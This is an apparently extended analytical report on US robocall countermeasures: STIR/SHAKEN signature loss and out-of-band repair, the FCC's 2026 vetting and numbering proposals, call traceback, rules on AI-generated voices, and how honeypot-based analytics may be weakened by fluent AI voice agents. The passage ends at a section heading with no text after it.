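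Signing between the large carriers appears to have stopped growing. The GSMA page presents their 85 percent as continued progress, but TNS (2024) reported the same figure for 2023. The remaining 15 percent may be harder to reach than the first 85.

Because nearly half of all calls arrive unsigned, a missing signature is weak evidence of fraud. A company that blocked unsigned calls would cut off schools, clinics and relatives along with the fraudsters. The FCC says lost signatures already hurt legitimate callers, because providers further along the route may wrongly label their calls as spam or block them.

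### Carrying signatures past older equipment

In Adei and colleagues' example of a route with six providers, the signature is lost when provider three converts the call for provider five's older, non-IP network. IETF's *Secure Telephone Identity Revisited (STIR) Out-of-Band Architecture and Use Cases* describes a way around this by sending the token over the internet while the call takes the old route. This method, called out-of-band delivery, depends on a call placement service, a database that holds tokens for calls being set up.

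In the version that ATIS standardized in 2021, provider three posts the token to a call placement service before it converts the call. That service copies the token to every other call placement service in the country. When provider six receives the call without a signature, it uses the calling and called numbers to retrieve the token. It then puts the token back into the Identity header and verifies the call as usual.

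ATIS has published two other methods for older networks, both listed in Mondaq's *FCC Rulemaking Targets the Non-IP Caller ID Authentication Gap*. One sends authentication information over the old circuits. The other is a variant of out-of-band delivery in which directly connected providers on the route agree to use the same call placement service, according to *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN*. This avoids copying every token across the country but takes more coordination.

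The repair can only restore a lost signature, so it doesn't help with a call that nobody signed. In the example, it works only if provider three posts the token. A retrieved token is also slightly weaker evidence than one that arrives with the call. The lookup uses only the two phone numbers, so the token shows that somebody recently signed a call between those numbers, and the provider infers that it was this call.

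In the IETF's version for phone companies, a token may stay in the database for at most 60 seconds, and Peterson notes that the receiving provider may have to wait for it before showing that a call is verified. Peterson also points out that a company needs an internet connection to the other side's call placement service to post a token. If that service sits in the receiving provider's own network, the same connection could carry the call itself with its signature attached, so out-of-band delivery is useful only where a web request gets through reliably and an internet call does not.

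### Protecting the tokens in transit

Adei and colleagues object to the ATIS design mainly on privacy grounds. Each token shows who is calling whom and when, the databases store it in readable form, and every operator in the country receives a copy. Research they cite used call records alone to identify a person with multiple sclerosis, a woman seeking an abortion and someone in frequent contact with a gun dealer. Operators, some of which are phone companies themselves, could also work out a competitor's call volumes and business partners.

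TransNexus, which runs one of these databases, is more reassuring. Its *STIR/SHAKEN Out-of-Band Call Placement Service* states that neither TransNexus nor anyone else can see the contents, and that a provider can retrieve a token only with the matching phone numbers and a valid certificate. Both accounts may be accurate, since TransNexus describes only its own service, while Adei and colleagues are concerned that the standard doesn't require other operators to do the same or give anyone a way to confirm that a copy has been deleted. The certificate requirement also offers limited protection, since any provider that can sign calls has one. Peterson prefers that the receiving provider run the database or have a contractor run it, because that provider will learn who is calling anyway.

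Adei and colleagues propose Sidecar, which keeps the databases but encrypts their records. Every provider on a call's route knows the call's details and can use them to obtain the same secret from a group of servers, through a cryptographic method that hides the details from the servers. The secret unlocks the record for that call. An outsider can't tell which database holds a given record or whose call it concerns. Once a record expires, nobody can read it, as long as at least one of the servers that handled it behaves honestly. Companies sign their requests as members of a group, which proves they are authorized without showing which company is asking.

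The researchers proved these properties mathematically and built a prototype on Amazon's cloud servers in several regions. They report that it added a fraction of a second to call setup, about the same as the existing out-of-band method, while using fewer resources. The short delay is encouraging, but a prototype cannot show whether phone companies would adopt the system, and the proof covers its design but not mistakes in running it.

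Sidecar could be most valuable for companies that don't want to wait for everyone else. There are more than 7,300 US providers by the researchers' count, and any provider on a call's route can strip its signature. With out-of-band delivery, a coalition of 50 could exchange signatures for calls among their own customers regardless of what the companies in between do. But secure delivery doesn't correct a false attestation. IETF's *VESPER OOB* (2026), an April draft, addresses part of that problem by combining out-of-band delivery with certificates tied to particular numbers. The certificates go into public logs so that others can spot a wrongly issued one.

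### Repairing old networks or retiring them

The US TRACED Act of 2019 directed the FCC to require signing on internet-based networks, but to give networks that rely on older technology more time until a suitable method "has been developed" for them and is "reasonably available". In April 2025 the FCC proposed to find that existing methods meet this test. Providers would then have two years either to finish moving to internet technology or to adopt one of the methods for the older equipment they keep. The FCC described a complete move as the best solution and the proposal as a way to protect the public in the meantime.

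That October, ATIS, which wrote the methods, told the FCC that "standards are not a proxy for regulations" and that regulators should do their own legal and factual analysis of whether a method is suitable before mandating it. This puts the FCC in an awkward position because the legal test depends on whether the methods are ready for use.

AT&T opposes the rules for a different reason. In March 2026 it told the FCC that new requirements for older networks would be a bad idea because the industry is already working hard to move off them (Dreid, 2026, *AT&T Says Robocall Call ID Fixes Must Focus On IP Networks*). Money a carrier spends on adding signatures to old switches can't go toward replacing them, and the fix becomes worthless once the switch is gone. Peterson's point about internet connections supports AT&T's argument, because a carrier that can reach a call placement service already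 has part of what it needs for internet calling.

Much depends on how soon carriers replace the old equipment. TNS attributes the 17.5 percent figure to small carriers modernizing far more slowly than large ones, and cites cost and a lack of technical staff as historical barriers. TNS sells a service for moving carriers off old equipment, so it has an interest in stressing the gap, but the gap is too wide to dismiss. AT&T is one of the seven carriers whose traffic with each other is already mostly signed, so waiting probably harms its customers less than it harms a rural phone company's customers.

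The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the FCC's proposal would let any carrier replace its switches instead of repairing them. The remaining dispute is over carriers that would miss the two-year deadline. A temporary fix is hard to justify for a carrier that will replace its switches in year three. But if a carrier has no replacement date, accepting AT&T's argument would leave calls from that carrier's customers unsigned indefinitely, so a deadline seems the better choice.

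The answer will matter more if the FCC adopts another proposal, from May 2026, to bar providers from accepting unsigned calls over internet connections. The older networks would then be the main place left where a call could lose its signature without anyone breaking a rule.

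## Vetting callers and removing providers that carry illegal calls

An attestation is a phone company's statement about its own customer. The signature protects that statement from alteration on its way to the other end of the call, but the statement is only as reliable as the checks the company made when it opened the customer's account, perhaps months earlier. A provider that checked nothing can send exactly the same token as one that inspected the customer's registration papers and called the office.

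US rules already require providers to do some vetting. Under the know-your-customer rule, an originating provider must take "affirmative, effective measures" to stop customers from using its network for illegal calls. Under the know-your-upstream-provider rule, every company on the route must take reasonable steps to ensure that the companies sending it calls are not using its network to carry a high volume of illegal traffic. The FCC has so far let each company decide how to comply.

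### Why providers vouch for callers they have not checked

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, Lingo Telecom gave level A signatures to the fake Biden calls, which discouraged people in the state from voting. By signing at level A, Lingo claimed to have verified that its customer could use the displayed number, but the number belonged to somebody else. According to the FCC, Lingo had relied on the customer's own certification about its numbers. The synthetic voice played no part in this failure, since an actor reading the same script would have received the same A.

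More careful providers can still lack the facts they need to vet a caller, because the customer's number comes from another company or because one or more resellers stand between the caller and the provider that signs the call. Both knowledge gaps can affect the same call. The FCC believes that fraudsters use them to hide from the signing provider.

Carriers also have a financial reason not to check callers. Numeracle, which sells caller-identity services, told the FCC that originating carriers earn money from "traffic volume, not traffic integrity", and concluded that the FCC could not trust them to vet callers however detailed its rules became. Numeracle would gain if carriers had to hand vetting to somebody else, but the carriers do have a conflict of interest. Voice agents probably make it a little worse. Phone companies bill for answered calls and earn almost nothing from a recording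 that people hang up on after ten seconds, but the agent in the 2024 vishing experiment kept people talking for nearly two minutes.

In its May 2026 proposal, the FCC names vague standards as the main cause of wrong attestations in one paragraph and dishonest providers as the main cause in the next. The difference matters because clearer rules only help companies that want to follow them.

No customer can have a right to use an invalid number, so an A on a call that displays one is always wrong. TNS, the call-analytics company, told the FCC that in the first half of 2025 certain top-tier carriers put an A on about 8 percent of their invalid-number calls, and the other carriers put one on 57 percent. The 57 percent could come largely from a few dishonest companies that sign a great many such calls. The 8 percent is harder to attribute to dishonesty, and some of it is surely due to carelessness.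 Dishonesty probably explains the wrong ratings at some companies and carelessness at others.

The American Bankers Association and other trade groups reported that, of 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers, more than half arrived with an A or a B attestation. A provider that gives a B makes no claim about the number, so it can honestly give one to a spoofed call. The figure therefore does not show how many of these attestations were wrong.

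### How much weight an A deserves

TransNexus ranks signing providers each month by the share of their signed calls that are robocalls. In its July 2026 ranking, the ten worst put level A on 98.6 percent of the calls they signed and level C on the rest. In its August ranking, the ten worst put level A on 71 percent and level C on 27 percent, and 69 percent of those C-level calls were robocalls. The companies on the two lists may differ. The credit bureau TransUnion cited an earlier TransNexus figure to the FCC that put the level A share at 89.4 percent. July's share was the highest of the three, but most calls from the worst signers carried an A in every count.

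An A-level attestation from one of those ten companies is no reassurance about a call. The July figures show how much A-level attestations still help across all providers.

| Calls | Share that were robocalls | Odds of a robocall | Odds relative to the overall figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 3.5% | 1 to 27.6 | 1 |
| Level A | 1.7% | 1 to 57.8 | 0.48 |
| Level B | 5.2% | 1 to 18.2 | 1.5 |
| Level C | 8.7% | 1 to 10.5 | 2.6 |

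An A attestation roughly halves the odds that a call is a robocall, and a C multiplies them by about 2.6. Suppose a carrier has looked at a call's timing and the number's history and puts the chance of a robocall at 50 percent. An A would lower that chance to 32 percent, and a C would raise it to 72 percent. These figures assume that the attestation adds information beyond the timing and history. The two will often overlap, so the real shift is probably smaller. The attestation level alone is too weak a reason to block or trust a call.

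The 3.5 percent could be the robocall share of signed calls or of all calls. TransNexus says "all calls", but under a heading about signed robocalls. The average of the three levels, weighted by traffic, is 3.3 percent, which suggests that the figure covers only signed calls. If it also covers unsigned calls, about 3.7 percent of the calls with no reported level would have to be robocalls, which is also believable. In that case the multipliers would stay the same, but they would compare each level with the average call instead of the average signed call.

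Companies that sell call protection often publish much higher figures. For example, TNS tagged as unwanted 10 to 12 percent of calls that had passed the number check, compared with TransNexus' 1.7 percent of A-level calls. "Unwanted" can include pushy sales calls dialed by hand. TNS also sees a different set of carriers, applies its own scoring, and does not limit its figure to level A. A percentage of "abuse" means little unless the vendor states what it counted as abuse and which calls make up the total.

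Numeracle told the FCC that 48 percent of illegal calls have an A, whereas the 1.7 percent is the share of A-level calls that are bad. In TransNexus' July data, A-level calls were 70 percent of all calls with a reported level but only 36 percent of robocalls with a reported level. So a call with an A can be less likely to be a robocall even though a large share of robocalls have an A.

A defender can probably learn more from who signed a call than from its attestation grade. ZipDX, a conferencing company that runs honeypots, reported to the FCC that 25 carriers accounted for 80 percent of the illegal calls it analyzed and 45 accounted for 90 percent. Although ZipDX sees only the calls that reach its own lines, 45 companies are about 0.4 percent of those listed in the Robocall Mitigation Database. This is a strong reason to remove bad providers before refining the grades that other providers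 assign.

### The proposals of 2026

The FCC opened four sets of proposals in 2026 that would tighten vetting, and adopted one set of rules.

| Month | Subject | Main change | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Number resale | Companies that resell phone numbers would make certifications and report on the numbers they pass on | Proposed |
| April | Customers | Originating providers would have to collect, verify, keep and recheck customers' identity details | Proposed |
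| May | Upstream providers and attestation | Detailed vetting of companies that send calls, and stricter conditions for an A | Proposed |
| July | Robocall Mitigation Database | Stricter filings, and measures to remove bad providers and keep them out | Proposed |
| November | Direct access to numbers | National security certifications, and a ban on certain Chinese firms | Adopted November 19 |

No final rule on the first four subjects appears to have followed by early December. The May proposal is the most detailed, and it is stricter on companies than the April proposal is on customers because there are far fewer companies to check. The United States has about 11,000 listed providers and about 471 million retail phone connections.

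Under the May proposal, a carrier asked to take calls from a small internet phone company would collect the company's legal name, its street address, its bank details, and the names of everyone who owns 10 percent or more. The carrier would also ask for copies of the leaders' government IDs, and ask about any investigations in the past five years and any refusals by other providers. It would then check that the company appeared in the database, held a signing credential if it needed one, and had no serious FCC enforcement history.

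The carrier would also have to check these answers. It would speak with an owner or manager, look for warning signs such as a copied website or AI-generated staff photos, and compare the applicant with companies it had dropped before. The conversation is a weaker test now that AI can hold one. After signing the contract, the carrier would monitor the company's traffic. It would refuse or end service if a reasonable provider would conclude that the company was likely to send illegal calls. The FCC would also delete "high volume" from the current rule, so that carriers would have to guard against any illegal call.

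The upstream rules would take effect at least 12 months after publication, and carriers would then have six months to review the companies they already serve. If the FCC published an order in January 2027, those reviews would be due in mid-2028 at the earliest.

The FCC proposes to write the three attestation levels into its own rules. It would accept the provider's own number assignments and delegate certificates as proof of a right to a number, but not a general promise from the customer, which is what Lingo accepted. To close the reseller gap, it would require the company that deals directly with the caller to choose the level. A reseller would then have to answer for its own callers, although a dishonest one could still lie about them.

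The FCC also asks whether stricter attestation would justify a ban on blocking or spam-labeling A-level calls. Such a ban looks like a mistake, because a fraudster with a properly assigned number can correctly receive an A, and carriers could not then block or label the call based on anything else they knew about it.

Better rules would also need enforcement. The Governance Authority, the industry body that controls signing credentials, told FCC staff that on its own initiative it had permanently revoked credentials only from providers that failed to pay fees or report revenue. It has revoked others after FCC enforcement actions, and some providers that drew complaints corrected their practices. To the FCC's knowledge, the Governance Authority has never suspended or removed a Certification Authority. The FCC proposes that the Governance Authority exchange information with the investigators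 who trace calls, act on informal complaints, and report quarterly on enforcement.

### Objections on privacy and cost

Vetting creates files of identity documents, and under the April proposal these could cover ordinary customers as well as company owners. Thousands of companies would hold these files, and some would be careless and a few dishonest. The FCC acknowledges that mandatory collection could create new risks without safeguards, and asks what those safeguards should be. A provider could record that it had checked a passport without keeping a copy, but investigators would then have less evidence after an illegal call.

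Checking an upstream company costs roughly the same whether that company sends a thousand calls a day or a million, so the cost per call is highest for the smallest businesses. Seth Walton of TNS said in the Business Wire announcement of its 2026 report that smaller carriers face "a fundamentally different financial calculus" from large ones. Carriers could also use vetting as an excuse to cut off competitors. The FCC would therefore require carriers to have an objectively reasonable basis for refusing service and to give written reasons five business days before ending it, which leaves a small company little time to find another route for its customers' calls.

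Some commenters want the FCC to go further. The National Consumer Law Center, for example, wants every provider on the route to block calls whose legality it cannot establish. That rule would stop more fraud, but it would probably also block many schools and clinics whose calls lose their signatures along the way. If ZipDX's concentration figures are even roughly right, a light check of every provider and close scrutiny of the few dozen with bad records would stop most of the fraud while blocking far fewer legitimate calls.

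### Who may obtain US numbers

A caller who rents a genuine number needs a company willing to supply it. Some internet phone companies have direct access, meaning they get numbers straight from the national administrator, while others buy them from a carrier or reseller. Direct access is much cheaper and makes advanced features easier to offer, according to AsiaOne's *US plans to ban Chinese telecom firms from direct access* (2026).

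The FCC tightened the conditions for direct access in December 2025 and published the rules in the Federal Register in February 2026 as *Numbering Policies for Modern Communications*. To keep their access, companies that already had it must file updated certifications within 30 days of the rules taking effect. In the December announcement, the FCC also asked how to restrict access for firms it considers a national security risk.

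On November 19, 2026, the FCC voted to bar China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom from direct access to US phone numbers (Mack, 2026: *FCC bans Chinese firms from direct access to US phone numbers*). New and existing holders of direct access must make national security certifications, according to Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*. Before the vote, the FCC had said it planned to exclude providers that use equipment from companies on its security-risk list, such as Huawei and ZTE.

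China's commerce ministry called the decision "malicious" and without factual basis, and warned that China might take "necessary measures" in response, according to The Straits Times' *China slams 'malicious' US ban on telecom firms' phone number access* (2026). The FCC presented the order as a way to keep numbers from "bad actors" behind illegal robocalls. Neither The Straits Times nor AsiaOne reports a robocall campaign traced to the three firms, and the FCC had already barred them from providing international phone service to the United States. The vote probably serves national security policy more than it protects people from illegal calls.

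Resale matters more to robocalls, because a ban on direct access does not stop someone from buying numbers from resellers. The FCC's March proposal says that some of the most extensive illegal schemes often involve resellers, and that the wide and indirect distribution of numbers partly enables these schemes. The law firm Mintz, in *FCC proposes new numbering policies to combat illegal robocalls* (2026), says the proposals include possible limits on multilevel resale and measures against "number cycling", in which callers keep switching numbers to avoid detection.

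### Tracing a call to its source

When an illegal call gets through, the Industry Traceback Group, a consortium that the FCC has registered for this purpose, can trace it. Investigators ask the terminating provider which company handed it the call, then ask that company the same question, and continue until a provider names the customer who made the call.

On May 1, 2026, three employees of Blue-Grace Logistics received calls on their personal cell phones. The caller claimed to be from the company's IT department and asked them to find and forward internal emails. Their phones displayed Blue-Grace's own toll-free number. The company checked with its phone provider, which confirmed that the calls had not come from its system. Blue-Grace then complained to the FCC.

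The FCC's *Notification of Suspected Illegal Traffic* (2026), a letter to the gateway provider RGTN USA, describes the trace. RGTN had brought the three calls into the United States from TheSwissXperts, a provider with a Swiss address. TheSwissXperts had received them from GUGUcompany, which did not answer the investigators, and the trace ended there.

RGTN had also carried other suspect calls from TheSwissXperts. Some impersonated a Texas police department and US Customs and Border Protection. Honeypots run by ZipDX and Verizon received recorded calls supposedly from Coinbase, Amazon or Walmart. One hoax emergency call led police to evacuate about 500 people from a conference at a New Jersey museum.

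The FCC classifies the Blue-Grace calls as live and does not suggest that an AI made them, but the pretext closely resembles one that the voice agent used in the 2024 experiment, when it posed as an IT technician. A trace of a voice agent's call would have gone the same way, because investigators follow the call's route and do not need to know who was talking. A single foreign company that does not respond can still hinder the trace.

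### From a warning to removal

The FCC cannot easily compel GUGUcompany to answer, so it pressured RGTN, the US company that let the calls in. It sent the letter on August 24, 115 days after the Blue-Grace calls and more than seven months after the earliest recorded call on its list. The FCC describes the traffic as "apparently illegal" in the letter, and RGTN may dispute this.

| Time | What RGTN must do, or what may follow |
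|---|---|
| Within 48 hours | Curb the illegal traffic and tell the FCC and the traceback group how. If RGTN fails, companies that receive its calls may block all of them without liability. |
| Within 14 days | Investigate, block the listed calls and similar ones unless they prove legal, and report the results |
| If the response is inadequate | The FCC may issue an initial order, to which RGTN can reply |
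| Up to a year after the initial order | The FCC may issue a final order that makes blocking compulsory 30 days later |

On the slowest path, mandatory blocking would begin more than a year after the letter. Voluntary blocking can start much sooner, but the companies best placed to do it earn money from the calls. The National Consumer Law Center pointed the FCC to SK Teleco, whose calls other carriers kept accepting even after they had learned from repeated tracebacks about its role in scam robocalls.

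Removal from the Robocall Mitigation Database is the harsher penalty. Since 2021, providers have filed their business details, certifications and a plan for preventing illegal calls in the database. Other US companies cannot accept calls directly from a provider whose filing is missing, so removal cuts the provider off from all of them at once. Before removing a provider, the FCC must give it a chance to correct its filing. The FCC's *Improving the Effectiveness of the Robocall Mitigation Database* (2026) reports more than 11,000 filings in July.

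Each company writes its own entry in the database, so a listing is not proof of vetting. RGTN and TheSwissXperts were both listed. The FCC is also looking into whether some entities create dummy filings that fraudsters can use to start sending calls quickly.

Removed operators can come back under a new company name. ACA International, a trade group for debt collectors, told the FCC that this was a recurring problem, and the Industry Traceback Group reported groups of providers that each appear to be one business using several names. The July proposal would try to keep removed operators from returning. Tracking people rather than company names seems the most promising approach, and the May proposal would support it by having carriers collect owners' names and compare new applicants with companies they had dropped. How long a removal keeps an operator out depends on how hard it is to get a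 new identity, and a company with a stand-in owner and a new address may still pass.

Lingo's case went much faster. The FCC sent it a cease-and-desist letter 16 days after the fake Biden calls. In August 2024, Lingo agreed to pay $1 million and follow stricter vetting and attestation procedures. The FCC separately fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million. Lingo was a US company with a business to protect, and investigators could identify the person responsible. They are unlikely to have either advantage when they must trace calls through two foreign companies and one of them does not reply.

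### The law on AI voices

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act forbids calling cell phones with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's prior consent, except in emergencies. In February 2024, about two weeks after the fake Biden calls, the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. A clinic therefore needs a patient's consent before its voice agent calls the patient's cell phone, even if the agent sounds exactly like the receptionist.

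The ruling covers some calls that the law on spoofing misses. The Truth in Caller ID Act forbids fraudulent spoofing, but it does not apply to a thief who calls from a properly rented number, because the thief has displayed nothing false. If the thief uses a voice agent to call cell phones without consent, however, the voice makes the call illegal, regardless of the number shown or the call's attestation. Regulators can then require the provider to stop the traffic without first proving fraud.

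They still have to prove that the voice was artificial. In the RGTN case, the messages were clearly recordings, and nobody could have consented to the calls because no customer held the honeypot numbers. One recording of a fluent agent may prove little. Recordings of the same voice holding several conversations at once would be much better evidence, but honeypots can collect them only if they keep the caller talking.

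The rules may still change. *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes changes to the rules for non-sales calls. Club for Growth, a conservative political group, has petitioned the FCC over how the law applies to AI voices. A looser consent rule would help clinics and campaigns, but it would remove the simplest legal ground for stopping a voice agent that calls from a genuine number.

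## Scoring, labelling and blocking calls in the network

The recipient's phone company has a second or two to decide how to handle an incoming call. It can ring the phone as usual, ring it with a warning such as "Spam Likely", send the caller to voicemail or refuse the call. It relies mostly on call analytics, software that scores a call largely on how the calling number has been used in the past.

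### How a call becomes a score

The terminating provider passes the calling number and the result of the signature check to an analytics engine. The engine keeps a running profile of each number and uses it to return a score or category. The provider decides which scores lead to a label or a block. Specialist companies run many of these engines, because one carrier sees only a fraction of the calls made from a number. TNS, for example, pools data from more than 150 providers. YouMail scores the calls that reach users of its app.

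The scoring formulas are trade secrets. Prasad, Dunlap and colleagues (2023), in *Diving into Robocall Content with SnorCall*, think the commercial methods probably resemble the behavioral methods in published research. Honest callers can produce any of the suspicious patterns, so an engine has to weigh several together.

| Signal | What raises the score | An honest caller who does the same |
|---|---|---|
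| Volume and timing | Hundreds of calls a day from one number | A pharmacy sending reminders |
| Answer rate and duration | Few answers, and calls that end in seconds | A school announcing a closure |
| Age of the number | Heavy calling soon after first use | A clinic that has just changed phone companies |
| Complaints | Many recipients report the number | A debt collector calling lawfully |
| Signature | A weak attestation, or a signer with a bad record | A caller whose signature was lost on an old switch |
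| Honeypot calls | Calls to lines that nobody uses | A town calling a number's previous holder |
| Audio or transcript | The same message from many numbers | A national chain with local branches |

The honeypot row is not hypothetical. Altwlkany and colleagues recorded a public works department announcing a collection day for hazardous household waste.

The engine runs before anyone has spoken, so "duration" means the length of earlier calls, and a number's first call has no history. Audio is also scarce because US carriers are not allowed to listen to their subscribers' calls (Prasad, Bouma-Sims and colleagues, 2020, *Who's Calling?*). Recordings come instead from honeypots and from apps that answer calls for their users.

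### What a label or a block rests on in law

The FCC's *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls, Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2019) allowed providers to block unwanted calls based on analytics if customers knew about the program and could opt out. According to the National Law Review, blocking here includes sending a call straight to voicemail or diverting it to a screening system. The FCC (2020) then protected terminating providers from liability for analytics-based blocking, as long as their "reasonable analytics" took account of caller ID authentication where it was available.

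The FCC's *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2021) extended the protection to network-wide blocking, but only for calls that are "highly likely to be illegal". The standard is much looser for programs that customers can opt out of, which may block a lawful sales call merely because people don't want it.

The FCC's 2025 order *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* requires every domestic provider to block calls based on a reasonable do-not-originate list, which contains numbers that should never place calls, such as a bank helpline that only receives them. The FCC also requires providers to make all reasonable efforts not to block calls from emergency services, and prohibits them from blocking a call to 911 unless they know without doubt that it is unlawful.

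Fewer legal rules apply to labelling than to blocking. The FCC's requirements for correcting mistaken blocks don't cover labels, and the blocking standards don't apply to a call that still rings. A "Spam Likely" label is in effect an analytics company's opinion, shown on the carrier's behalf, and doesn't mean that anyone has found the call illegal.

### What the honeypot studies found

In a 2020 study, Prasad and colleagues operated up to 66,606 phone lines for 11 months. They never gave out the numbers but logged 1,481,201 calls, about one per line every eight days. On roughly 3,000 lines, they answered with a recorded "Hello" and saved up to 60 seconds of audio. They converted each recording into an audio fingerprint, a compact code that is nearly the same for two copies of one sound, and grouped the recordings that matched. Of the 54,504 recordings with enough speech, 34,150 fell into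 2,687 groups, or campaigns.

The campaigns rarely reused numbers. The largest made 6,055 calls and displayed almost as many numbers. Providers could already block calls from invalid, unassigned and do-not-originate numbers, but only 3.2 percent of the calls that reached the honeypot met those conditions, though other carriers may have stopped more of them along the way. Matching the audio worked far better because, the researchers argued, changing numbers is cheap while producing a different message for every call is expensive. That assumption was reasonable in 2020 but may not hold for AI voice agents, which can vary what they say on each call.

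SnorCall, the system in the 2023 study, examined what callers said. From January 2020 to November 2021, a honeypot of 5,949 lines answered 1.36 million calls. Audio matching placed 232,723 of them in 26,791 campaigns, counted month by month. SnorCall transcribed one call from each campaign and labeled its topic by combining many simple rules, such as whether the text mentions "social security". Prasad and colleagues checked the system against 300 transcripts they had labeled by hand, and it was right 90 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the topic.

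Those figures overstate how well the labelling works. For calls offering to improve a firm's business listing, accuracy was 98 percent, but only 64 percent of the transcripts given that label were actually such calls. These calls were rare in the sample, so a few mislabelled transcripts of other calls made up a large share of those flagged.

*Characterizing Robocalls with Multiple Vantage Points* (Prasad, Nahapetyan and Reaves, 2024) compared five sources of data, including ten million calls to the researchers' own honeypot since 2019, calls to a commercial honeypot that talks to callers, and 13.7 million complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. One test measured how many calls, at most, a list of known bad numbers could block.

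| Source of the blocklist | Calls it could block at the university honeypot | Calls it could block at the commercial honeypot |
|---|---|---|
| The same honeypot | 42.6% | 55.3% |
| The other honeypot | 16.3% | 9.8% |
| FTC complaints | 21.1% | 12.1% |

A list was much less useful on lines other than the ones that produced it. Even these figures are upper limits, since they assume that each number was already on the list when it called. In practice, complaints about a number usually arrived after it had called a honeypot.

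The commercial honeypot also captured speech that a silent one misses. One caller to the silent honeypot asked for the business owner and hung up after six seconds without a reply. When the commercial honeypot answered the same campaign with short prompts, the caller kept talking. Speech made up more than a tenth of the call in 66.8 percent of calls to the commercial honeypot, compared with 42 percent at the university's honeypot. The commercial honeypot also collected nearly ten times as many callback numbers in 2024, but it had recorded about eleven times as many calls that fit a campaign, so volume alone could explain that difference.

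In every study, some recordings matched no campaign at all.

| Recordings | Period | With enough speech to compare | Matched no campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| University honeypot, 2020 study | 2019–20 | 54,504 | 37% |
| University honeypot, SnorCall | 2020–21 | 371,045 | 37% |
| University honeypot, 2024 study | 2019–24 | 588,097 | 39% |
| Commercial honeypot that talks back | 2024 | 344,254 | 69% |
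| Altwlkany and colleagues, US calls | 2025–26 | 16,177 | 72% |

The 72 percent is not comparable with the older figures, because Altwlkany and colleagues looked for dense groups of about 50 similar US calls, while the 2024 study accepted pairs. It therefore doesn't prove that callers have started to vary their words. The 69 percent is more interesting because it comes from the same method that left 39 percent unmatched at the university honeypot. A shorter recording period gave small campaigns less time to repeat themselves, but callers who get replies probably also say different things from call to call.

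### What a fluent agent changes

AI voice agents most weaken methods that match calls by wording. In the 2024 study, two transcripts counted as the same campaign if they were at least 90 percent alike. The average transcript had 70 words, so two calls could differ by only about half a sentence. If a voice agent rephrased its pitch, its calls would exceed that difference almost immediately and would not be matched.

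This would be a real loss, because comparing what callers said linked calls that their numbers did not. Only 3 percent of the numbers that called the commercial honeypot also called the university one, but 10.5 percent of the commercial honeypot's campaigns appeared at both, and those campaigns made up a third of its grouped calls.

Comparing the meaning of calls should hold up better. On the similarity scale that Altwlkany and colleagues used, however, unrelated callers scored 0.52, while callers grouped by timing and targets scored 0.73. The gap is clear across hundreds of groups, but the similarity score for two calls is weak evidence of whether they belong together.

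Call length becomes a misleading signal. In the 2020 honeypot, 48 percent of recorded calls ended within a second. The deceptive calls in the 2024 vishing experiment lasted 109 seconds on average, so a number used that way would look like a business talking to its customers. A clinic's 20-second reminders still look like spam. A scoring engine that kept its old weight on call length would rate the fraudster's number too favorably and the clinic's too harshly.

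Call volume per number was already a weak signal. YouMail estimated that one loan campaign made 70 million calls in February 2026 from at least 50,000 numbers. Each number therefore made at most 1,400 calls on average, or 50 a day, which a diligent salesperson could dial by hand. The campaign was still easy to recognize because it played a uniform message.

With voice agents, a campaign can get the same result from far fewer calls. In the earlier cost example, a recording needed 1,000 dialed numbers to produce five conversations with a worker. An agent that talks to everyone who answers would need to dial only 50. Small campaigns also tend to miss honeypots. Altwlkany and colleagues had about 12,000 US honeypot lines, and the country has about 471 million retail phone connections, so a campaign that dialed 100,000 numbers at random would reach their lines two or three times. A campaign that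 worked from a stolen list of bank customers might never reach them.

People report obvious nuisance calls right away, but someone who thinks they had a pleasant talk with their bank will probably not complain until the money is gone. Complaints are already sparse. Over 143 days, only about 4 percent of the numbers that called the commercial honeypot also appeared in FTC complaints.

An AI voice agent's fluency doesn't change the age of the calling number or the call's signature. A signature alone offers little reassurance, since about 80 percent of the calls that arrived at both honeypots in May 2024 were signed. TNS reports that 17 percent of confirmed spoofed calls carry A-level attestation, the grade that roughly halves the odds that a call is a robocall.

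### What still links the calls

A calling campaign needs accounts, phone numbers and people to call, however well its AI agents talk. The originating provider has the best view of the accounts and numbers. It can see, for example, that 300 accounts registered as small businesses pay with the same card, log in from the same IP address or ordered their numbers on the same afternoon. The recipient's carrier can't see the billing records, but it may notice that a block of neighboring numbers became active at once.

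Renting a large pool of numbers is conspicuous and leaves a record of the order. At the $1.15 a month per number that the vishing researchers paid, the loan campaign's 50,000 numbers would cost $57,500 a month. Bulk buyers surely pay less, and spoofers pay nothing because they don't rent the numbers they use.

The numbers a campaign calls can also identify it. Altwlkany and colleagues linked US calling numbers by timing and shared targets. They found 702,984 links among 201,913 numbers, and the numbers separated almost completely into distinct groups without further analysis.

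A carrier could try the same with its millions of real lines, but it would be harder because ordinary people also get calls from their dentist and their children's school, and each shared recipient would link unrelated callers. Even in a honeypot, Altwlkany and colleagues had to drop the ten most widely called lines in each region for this reason.

Callback numbers have been another good lead for investigators. About 45 percent of the calls in the SnorCall study gave one, and the scammer has to control that number for the scheme to work. Of 3,225 such numbers, 881 were used in more than one campaign, including one that served both a health insurance pitch and a car warranty pitch. The typical callback number lasted only eight days, so investigators have to be quick. Voice agents may make callback numbers rarer, because a caller who can complete the scam in one conversation doesn't need to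 be called back.

Campaigns find it harder to escape the record of the providers that carry their calls. Prasad and colleagues studied FTC enforcement actions against US gateway providers and found that about 99 percent of the affected campaigns stopped afterwards. The few that continued had spread their calls across as many as ten providers.

The 99 percent figure overstates the effect of the investigations. The researchers defined a campaign by its recording, so a gang that switched scripts would be counted as stopped. Investigations also came an average of 387 days after the first observed call, by which time some campaigns would have ended anyway. Even so, pressure on a provider works regardless of what its callers say, and a few dozen carriers seem to account for most illegal calls.

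### How many flagged calls are innocent

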